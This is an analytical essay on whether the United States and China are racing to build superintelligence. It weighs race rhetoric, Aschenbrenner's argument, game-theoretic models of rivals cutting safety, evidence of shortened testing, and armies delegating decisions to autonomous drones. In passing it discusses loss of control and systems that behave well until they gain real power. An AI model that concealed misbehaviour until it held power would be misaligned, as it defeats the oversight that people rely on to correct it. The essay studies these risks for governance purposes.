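Much of the competition between the United States and China is about economic strength, which also brings military power. Scharre compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, and China's share had fallen to 6 per cent from about a third in 1790. A government that remembers this history has good reason to fear falling behind in AI, even if it doesn't expect superintelligence or plan a war.

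In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. Congress did not have to follow the advice, but the idea behind it was already influential. Transformer describes how members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would keep a lasting advantage. Such fears were part of why the administration imposed export controls on advanced chips in October 2022.

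The Trump administration talks about a race even more often, but it seems to want a different prize. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance the goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is mostly a contest over markets. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which fits any of the three contests.

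US chip sales to China are some of the best evidence on American intentions because the US gives something up by making them. The administration has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that superintelligence was close and would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its main rival the hardware to build it. The sales make more sense for a government that wants other countries to depend on American products. Sacks argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than giving China a reason to make its own chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

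China's public documents suggest a contest over economic growth. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and many American officials and defence contractors took this as a challenge. But China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, lift the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests something useful in many industries more than a machine that surpasses its makers. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity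 and the internet.

Public documents would look much the same if China had a secret programme, so the government's actions are better evidence. It has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led attempt to build AGI by American methods would need. Private investment also gives little sign of a race to AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors, including the proceeds of its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending may partly reflect a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks AGI will need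 a body and experience of the physical world.

Chinese military writing gives more support to the idea of a rivalry. Scharre cites Chinese scholars who imagine a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. His sources include a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College on how AI would disrupt the rules of war. American officers and analysts have written about the same prospect, which they call "hyperwar". These writings, although they are not orders, show that people on both sides expect speed to matter and expect the other side to pursue it.

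*The most dangerous fiction* (2026), a book chapter by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he says more directly that American companies are racing to AGI and China is not. The evidence about state plans mostly supports him, but it comes from few independent observers. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. They limit their claim to how China behaves in public, and cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence.

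So the first step holds in a modest form. Both countries are pursuing military AI, and the United States, at least, treats the other's progress as a threat. Evidence of a race to superintelligence is much easier to find among American companies than in either state's plans.

### How talk of a race could start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They wrote the paper in late 2017, soon after China announced its plan for 2030. They feared that talk of a race could itself make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, so they looked for ways of describing AI that might encourage cooperation instead.

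Suppose that officials in Washington believe China is racing to superintelligence. They cannot see into Chinese laboratories, so they assume the worst from ambiguous evidence and mistake a data centre built to serve hospitals for a place to train a superintelligence. They spend more, restrict exports and classify research. Officials in Beijing, who had been thinking mainly about factories, now see a rival trying to dominate them and hiding its progress. If they respond with a crash programme of their own, Washington's belief comes true. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, call such a belief a "hyperstition" and argue that race talk creates a security dilemma more than it describes one.

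Some official assessments already assume the worst about rivals. The US National Security Commission on AI wrote in 2021, in a passage that Scharre quotes, that Russia and China would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. The commission sensibly concluded that the United States should urge everyone to test more. But a commander who believes the same thing could just as easily decide that rigorous testing is unnecessary because the other side does without it. Secrecy makes such beliefs harder to correct, because a country that hides how it tests gives its rival no reason to believe it tests carefully.

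Race talk can also weaken the people in a rival country who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but American language could plausibly affect Chinese policy in this way even if nobody in Beijing wants a race.

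In the United States, people who oppose rushing AI development risk being treated as disloyal. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation, on a panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who heads a lobby group funded by Meta, claimed that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for Chinese propaganda. Two years earlier, California was considering a bill to make developers test their most powerful models for safety. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents can use such arguments to defeat a safety rule without anyone discussing whether the rule would work.

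Some people who talk about a race have a commercial reason to do so. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The other side has interests too, and neither side's interests settle whether China is racing. Nvidia, which earns money from foreign sales, says that America wins by sharing its technology. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's views on AGI.

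The stronger claim, that race talk has already made China race, has little support so far. Americans have been warning of a Chinese bid for AI supremacy since 2017, yet China's 2026 plan still only proposes to "explore" paths to AGI. If American words alone could start a crash programme, there would probably be clearer signs of one by now. The self-fulfilling effect is easier to see in the United States, where the belief that China is racing has shaped export controls, military strategy and arguments over regulation. That belief may be enough to make the United States hurry, since a country can cut safety margins to beat a rival that is not trying to win.

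### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that China would try hard to build AGI once its leaders saw what was at stake, and that the United States should plan for a full Chinese effort. He did not claim that such an effort was already under way.

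Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to act like billions of automated scientists and complete decades of military research in a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage this would give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition's equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He also thinks such a lead would overcome nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

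He argues that China could compete by outbuilding the United States and by stealing its technology. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Huawei's chips seemed only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalents in performance per dollar. In a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American researchers had better algorithms, and he thought this advantage might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But the laboratories protected their secrets so badly that China could steal the algorithms or copy a finished model.

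Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power permanently. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt, and robots programmed for perfect obedience would not. He says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but points to its mass detention of Uyghurs and suppression of freedoms in Hong Kong as reasons not to rely on its restraint. He also worries that North Korea and terrorist groups could use stolen AI to make new biological weapons.

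Aschenbrenner's argument is also about safety. He accepts that a superintelligence would be difficult to control and that its developers might have to pause for, say, six months at a critical point, or use much of their computing power for alignment research. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and keep three-quarters of its lead, but one two months ahead would fall four months behind, so it would probably not pause.

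He considers a treaty unrealistic. If both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, they would also know that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good, and each would be tempted to break the agreement. He proposes instead that the United States and its allies win a comfortable lead and then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI in return for accepting limits, much as the United States did with nuclear power.

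This is a stronger argument than the slogan that America must beat China, because it explains why someone worried about loss of control might still want to go faster. It holds only if the lead is large and lasts, and if the people who hold it are willing to use it up. These conditions can be tested.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

All three parts of that condition are open to doubt. Arbel and Tokson question the size and durability of the lead, arguing that AI knowledge spreads so easily that moving faster often helps the country behind. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach succeeded, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, which means training one model on another's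 answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Aschenbrenner could reply that these leaks are why he wants much tighter security. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while much AI knowledge can be passed on in a paper or by an employee who changes jobs. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that an American company that reached superintelligence might not stay far ahead of Chinese laboratories, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

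The United States can also be far ahead of China without any American company being far ahead of the others. American laboratories change places at the top of the rankings almost every month, according to Arbel and Tokson. A company that is a year ahead of China but only a few weeks ahead of its American competitors can't pause for long without losing its lead over them. The government could order all the American companies to pause together, but it would first have to know how far behind China was, and secrecy on both sides makes that hard to judge. If it overestimated China's progress, it could keep racing even with a two-year lead.

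Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would be willing to slow down, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Hegseth's memorandum gives those doubts some support. In it, he states that the US military already leads its adversaries in adopting AI, and he treats this lead as a reason to accelerate rather than a chance to slow down. However, his order concerns existing commercial models, so it cannot show what a president would do during an intelligence explosion.

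China might also attack or sabotage the American project while it still could. Aschenbrenner says that an American superintelligence could destroy China's nuclear deterrent without heavy American losses, and Chinese leaders would have reason to act first if they believed this. He objects to treaties because a government afraid of permanent inferiority would not keep them, but such a government is also unlikely to accept permanent inferiority without a treaty. The plan could still work if Chinese leaders noticed the threat too late, though he expects them to recognize the importance of AGI. American nuclear weapons might also deter them, but he expects new weapons to upset deterrence repeatedly during this period.

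Arbel and Tokson argue that a country cannot win this race for good just by finishing first, because its rival can keep working. The winner would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and then monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Aschenbrenner hopes that an offer of shared benefits would make such measures unnecessary. But if China turned the offer down, the United States would have to choose between coercing a nuclear power and letting the race continue.

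The commentary *Nuclear fallacy*, also from the Lowy Institute, starts from much the same premise as Aschenbrenner but reaches a bleaker conclusion. It argues that if the first country to build AGI gains a nearly permanent monopoly, each side has an incentive to launch first, even with a system it knows is unsafe. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the premise, arguing that presenting AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner says he is only describing.

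The dispute depends largely on how decisive an early lead would be. If it would be decisive, Aschenbrenner is right that losing could be disastrous, but China then has the strongest reason to stop the United States from keeping the lead. If it would not be decisive, China has less reason to strike, but the United States also gives up less by slowing down. Racing for the sake of safety makes most sense when the lead is big enough to allow a long pause but too small to frighten the other side into acting. Aschenbrenner does not show that such a lead exists, or that a government could recognise it in time.

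## Why rivals might cut back on safety

A government that wants its AI to be safe may still cut back on safety if it expects a less careful rival to finish first otherwise. This reasoning leads to haste, the second step towards a Skynet-style outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models it mathematically. The teams in the model understand the danger, and each makes the best choice it can given what the others do. Together they still take risks that they would have no reason to take if they could all agree to be careful.

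### How a race lowers safety

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for every team.

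Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If μ is 10, precautions hardly affect who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research, because developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. The teams are in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. They are in equilibrium when no team can do better by changing its own level.

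To find that level, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing, because its own success pays 1, a rival's pays 1 − *e*, and either AI succeeds with probability *s*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is ε/*n*.

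The two balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formula gives a safety level of 1/2 and a 1/2 chance of disaster. If both teams started from complete safety, a team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. The better odds would add one point to its expected payoff and the extra danger would subtract only half a point, so both teams cut. They stop at 1/2, where the gain has shrunk to half a point and equals the loss. Each team's chance of winning is still 50 per cent, but its expected payoff has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4.

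Lower enmity sharply reduces the chance of disaster, to 1/3 at *e* = 0.75 and to 0 at *e* = 0.5, where losing to a successful rival is no longer bad enough to justify any added danger. Adding teams raises the chance of disaster. It is 4/5 for five teams with an enmity of 1, because each team expects to win only one time in five and so cares less about the safety of an AI it will probably never build. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms similarly shifts its resources towards speed.

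### What rivals know about each other

If every team can see every other team's capability, only the two strongest affect the outcome. When the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win has an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It therefore gives up the chase when *s* − Δ is at most *s*(1 − *e*), which is when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or chooses complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

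A team that is only slightly ahead therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is 2/3. If *e* is 0.5 instead, the average chance of disaster is 5/12.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case in which each team knows only its own capability. For two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

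| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The danger is lowest in every row when teams have no information, because informed teams can tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak knows that it needs luck or risk to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that taking many precautions could let the rival win. But more information doesn't always mean more danger. At the two lower levels of enmity, teams that know only their own strength take more risks than teams that know everyone's. The danger also depends on the number of teams. With five teams and *e* = 1, it is 4/5 without information and 5/6 with either kind.

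Later models make secrecy look less attractive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that when capabilities are revealed, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues had already warned that secrecy could hinder the trust that rivals need for an agreement.

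### "Better dead than Red"

Armstrong and colleagues consider enmity only up to 1. Above that, a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Their formula for teams without information still works in this range, and with two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 2, it gives a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

In a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race might reason similarly and accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. They compare several powers doing this at once to global Russian roulette.

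Taken literally, the slogan means an enmity above 1. But officials can accept a double-digit risk with much less enmity than that, as an example in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) shows. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards a Chinese victory as equally bad as a loss of control. It goes ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. Enmity is 1 in this example, but any enmity above 0.5 would lead to the same choice if China were sure to control its own system. An agreement that cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse the choice even at an enmity of 1.

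During the wartime race to build an atomic bomb, physicists discussed whether the first test might destroy the Earth's atmosphere. Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Enmity, in the sense of how bad defeat by a rival seems compared with catastrophe, is a judgement that leaders make, and it can change faster than a country's technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives this idea some support. In the model, when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

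### How realistic the assumptions are

The model allows only one winner, and what the losers build has no effect. This probably exaggerates the pressure to hurry, because second place is often worth something, as it was for DeepSeek after OpenAI released o1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory, so a race in which leads count for less should be safer. But the model also leaves out the danger that a careless team that finishes second can still complete its AI and lose control of it.

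*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model in which safety work always slows AI development, and it calls this lost speed an "alignment tax". That assumption fits a test that delays a release by two months. It fits less well with work that makes a system do what its users ask, since a commander has little use for a drone that ignores orders. Competition can therefore encourage states to make systems reliable in ordinary use. It gives them much less reason to guard against rare failures, or against a system that behaves well until it has real power, because a system without those safeguards would look just as good in daily use. Haste can also slow a country down, since minor accidents might turn the public against AI.

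*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model treats disaster as a single event that ruins everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers advance through many rounds, and careful ones pay a cost and move more slowly, while careless ones bear the risk themselves. For a country deciding whether to wait, waiting is fairly safe if a rival's disaster would stay within the rival's borders, but it offers no protection if the disaster would reach everyone.

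In standard economic theory, a firm facing a very risky investment does best to delay it, because its own losses are at stake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* bases its argument on a different case, in which a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it. The catastrophe then has no effect on the choice between going first and going second, and only the prize matters. This is a precise version of the familiar claim that "if we don't build it, they will", which assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead and will be no more careful. If one country's restraint makes the other's project less likely or slower, the danger affects the choice again.

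The model has no regulator either. A national government can remove much of the pressure on its own companies by setting the same minimum standard for all of them, but it can't set one for a foreign rival. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares forms of governance rather than modelling a race. It concludes that governance below the national level, though common and useful against some risks, is not enough when the rewards of harmful behaviour outweigh the social penalties. Foreign competition can also weaken the domestic rules that would otherwise slow a race between companies, since opponents can cite competition with China as a reason to reject them, as they did in California.

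Finally, the teams choose their level of safety once and never learn anything, whereas real developers can slow down after a frightening test result. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that they can reach safely. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other both pause when they are slightly above that level of capability, but race once they are far above it. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour slowing down. But for a range of moderate dangers, the same two firms could settle into either pausing or racing. Under one version of the assumptions, racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

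### When restraint depends on trust

The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how far competing teams cut safety, but not whether they would agree to stop. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine this question in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, using a simpler choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects risks. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower probability, *x*, of being first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AGI or war.

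Against a rival that keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings an average gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. Take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, numbers chosen only for illustration, so that the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. What happens next depends on the cost:

- If *c* is 10, a country gets 60 when both hold back and 70 when it accelerates alone. Each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to act in a way that leaves both worse off.
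- If *c* is 30, accelerating alone yields only 50, so neither country wants to break a shared restraint that gives it 60. But if both are already accelerating, they get 30 each, and a country that slowed down alone would get 10. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects.

Both cases involve danger, but the second is a game of trust because the shared harm from hurrying is larger than what a country could expect to gain by hurrying alone. Trust doesn't have to be complete. In this example, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 20/*c*, which is two-thirds when *c* is 30 and one-tenth when *c* is 200.

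In the RAND model, a country never gains by slowing down alone, because one hasty country is enough to bring the full harm on both. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those they might change. If a second hasty project made a catastrophe much more likely, a country might do better to slow down even while its rival raced. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, also argues that racing is not always the best strategy, and that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

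The RAND report also covers a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress while they wait. Let *C* be what a country earns in a round when both keep to the baseline, and *F* what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country commits to a single pace, restraint holds when *C* − *F* is greater than ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*). With the numbers from the first case above, a country must earn about 1.1 more per round at the baseline than by accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 10 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when people believe AGI is close.

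Restraint may be even harder in practice, since a country or company that hurries often earns more in the meantime. The threat of retaliation can help. If each side will accelerate permanently once the other does, and AGI is distant enough, restraint can last as long as both sides gain more from ordinary progress at the baseline pace than in a race. But the threat is useless if neither side can tell when the other has accelerated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another RAND model to include risks that accumulate over time. These risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

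### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman claim more than the RAND report does. Advocates of racing usually assume that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, the race is a game of trust and racing is self-defeating.

The leading project risks a preventive attack by its rivals. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. Its rivals may not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and the leader doesn't need to race either. The leader may hide the project, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to conceal. Or its rivals may believe they can still win, but this requires a close race, which leaves no spare time for safety and rules out the comfortable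 lead in Aschenbrenner's plan. Theft creates a similar bind, because the lead disappears if spies can steal the technology, and an attack becomes more tempting if they can't.

AI that gave one state a decisive military advantage could make loss of control both more damaging and more likely. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Such an advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Control is hardest during a sudden jump, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on a far stronger one, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones.

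The point about damage follows from the assumption. The point about likelihood is weaker, because a country could also pull ahead steadily while its rivals underestimated its progress. Katzke and Futerman consider this possible but unlikely, because they expect rivals to see the outcome coming and knowledge to spread across borders. Their assumption that governments are well informed supports this view, but real governments may be slower to notice.

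Katzke and Futerman also worry that whoever controls a superintelligence could seize power at home, and they think a project built quickly and in secret would be especially hard to reconcile with democracy. This is a good reason for American citizens to oppose a race, but it may not deter a leader who expects to share control of the superintelligence. It is therefore doubtful that "the United States" has a single set of preferences that a model of the race can use.

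Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice between racing and holding back with simple payoffs. Two countries that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. A country that races alone gets 2, while the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification can be far from perfect and still work. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the required chance would rise to one-half. If it were worth less than 2, racing alone would be better than mutual restraint, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

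So this conclusion depends on governments believing that the dangers are large. A president who thinks engineers will solve the control problem, and that China would never dare attack, can accept both assumptions behind a race and still see a prisoner's dilemma. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want to win a race for markets, which is closer to what the Trump administration describes. They don't expect a decisive military advantage, so they have no particular reason to expect the sudden jump that would make control so difficult.

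### Evidence of shortened testing

The theoretical models show that competition could reduce safety, but they don't measure whether it has. Much of the evidence that writers on AI races cite is indirect and concerns companies, although armed forces increasingly buy those companies' AI models.

Grey and Segerie write that when one developer announces a breakthrough, others often respond with their own releases and cut planned safety evaluations short. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to the resignations of several well-known safety researchers in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligence. It cites a report in The Economist that they were concerned commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. The researchers knew the work first-hand, but they had also fallen out with their employers,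 and their complaints about priorities do not show how many tests a company dropped.

Other signs show hurry without showing any loss of safety. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, urged its AI staff in 2025 to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI, but longer hours could even leave more time for testing. Hegseth's order to treat testing and certification as possible "blockers" is more direct evidence of the attitude the models predict, though it does not show which tests the military has skipped. Rendall and colleagues note that when the Department of Government Efficiency targeted recently hired federal employees for dismissal in early 2025, the move affected most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. That reduced the state's ability to check AI systems, but the dismissals covered the whole government and had no obvious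 connection to China.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The models would predict such a call from a company that dislikes the pace but sees little point in slowing down alone. However, his statement is about the industry and doesn't measure anyone's testing.

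Better evidence would come from comparing how long developers planned to test a model with how long they actually did, and checking whether the time shrank when a competitor was about to release something similar. The comparison would also have to account for innocent reasons for shorter testing, such as automated tests that do the same work faster. Records of testing times would be even harder to get for military systems, because a government that has cut its testing short has good reason to hide this from its rivals.

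## Whether armed forces would hand decisions to AI

Competition may push states to build AI systems in a hurry, but such a system usually can't fire a weapon until somebody gives it the authority. This delegation is the third step towards a Skynet-style outcome. It can be narrow, as when a drone picks out one vehicle to attack, or broad, as when a program directs a whole campaign. Skynet had broad authority. The evidence from current wars mostly concerns narrow authority, although an army could move from narrow to broad in small steps.

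The Pentagon distinguishes three levels of autonomy in weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly matches having a human in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon can select targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, which is known as having a human on the loop. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person.

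### Why armies would delegate

Speed is the most familiar reason for armed forces to hand decisions to AI. A force has to notice something, decide what to do and act. If it completes this cycle faster than its enemy, the enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, called this operating at "machine speed" (Michael Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026).

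Suppose a person needs ten seconds to approve a shot and an automated defence needs one. If only one side drops the approval, it gains nine seconds. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, but a side that restored it would fall nine seconds behind. If both sides kept removing people from decisions, combat might eventually reach the "battlefield singularity" that Chinese military scholars have described. Scharre thinks that point is decades away. Speed is a much better reason to automate some tasks than others. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, while planners choosing next month's targets have more time.

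Jamming creates a different problem, because even a pilot who reacts fast enough cannot control a drone once the enemy has cut the radio link. Designers have to decide in advance whether the drone will then crash, fly home, or use onboard software to find a target. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a report from June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones with no communications link. The drones identified targets themselves and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. A month later, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders found an Nvidia chip and cameras on board but apparently no antenna, and concluded that it had flown fully autonomously.

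Neither case is firmly established. The Ukrainian claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who may have an interest in showing that such weapons work. The Russian case is inferred from wreckage. The drone had no antenna and could have been following a route to fixed coordinates, although its chip and cameras suggest that it was doing more than that. If the reports are right, both armies have used weapons that, like artillery shells, could not be called back, but that also chose whom to hit. The drones would not have been defying orders, since they could not receive any.

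Large numbers of drones also create a shortage of pilots. An army with 500 drones needs 500 pilots if each drone has its own. If 25 people supervise 20 drones each and divide their attention equally, each drone gets three seconds of every minute. That is enough time to notice that a drone has crashed, but not to judge whether a truck is a military target. The US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, missiles, combat vehicles and obstacle-breaching systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army's list also includes supply boats, which need a good deal of autonomy but no authority to use force.

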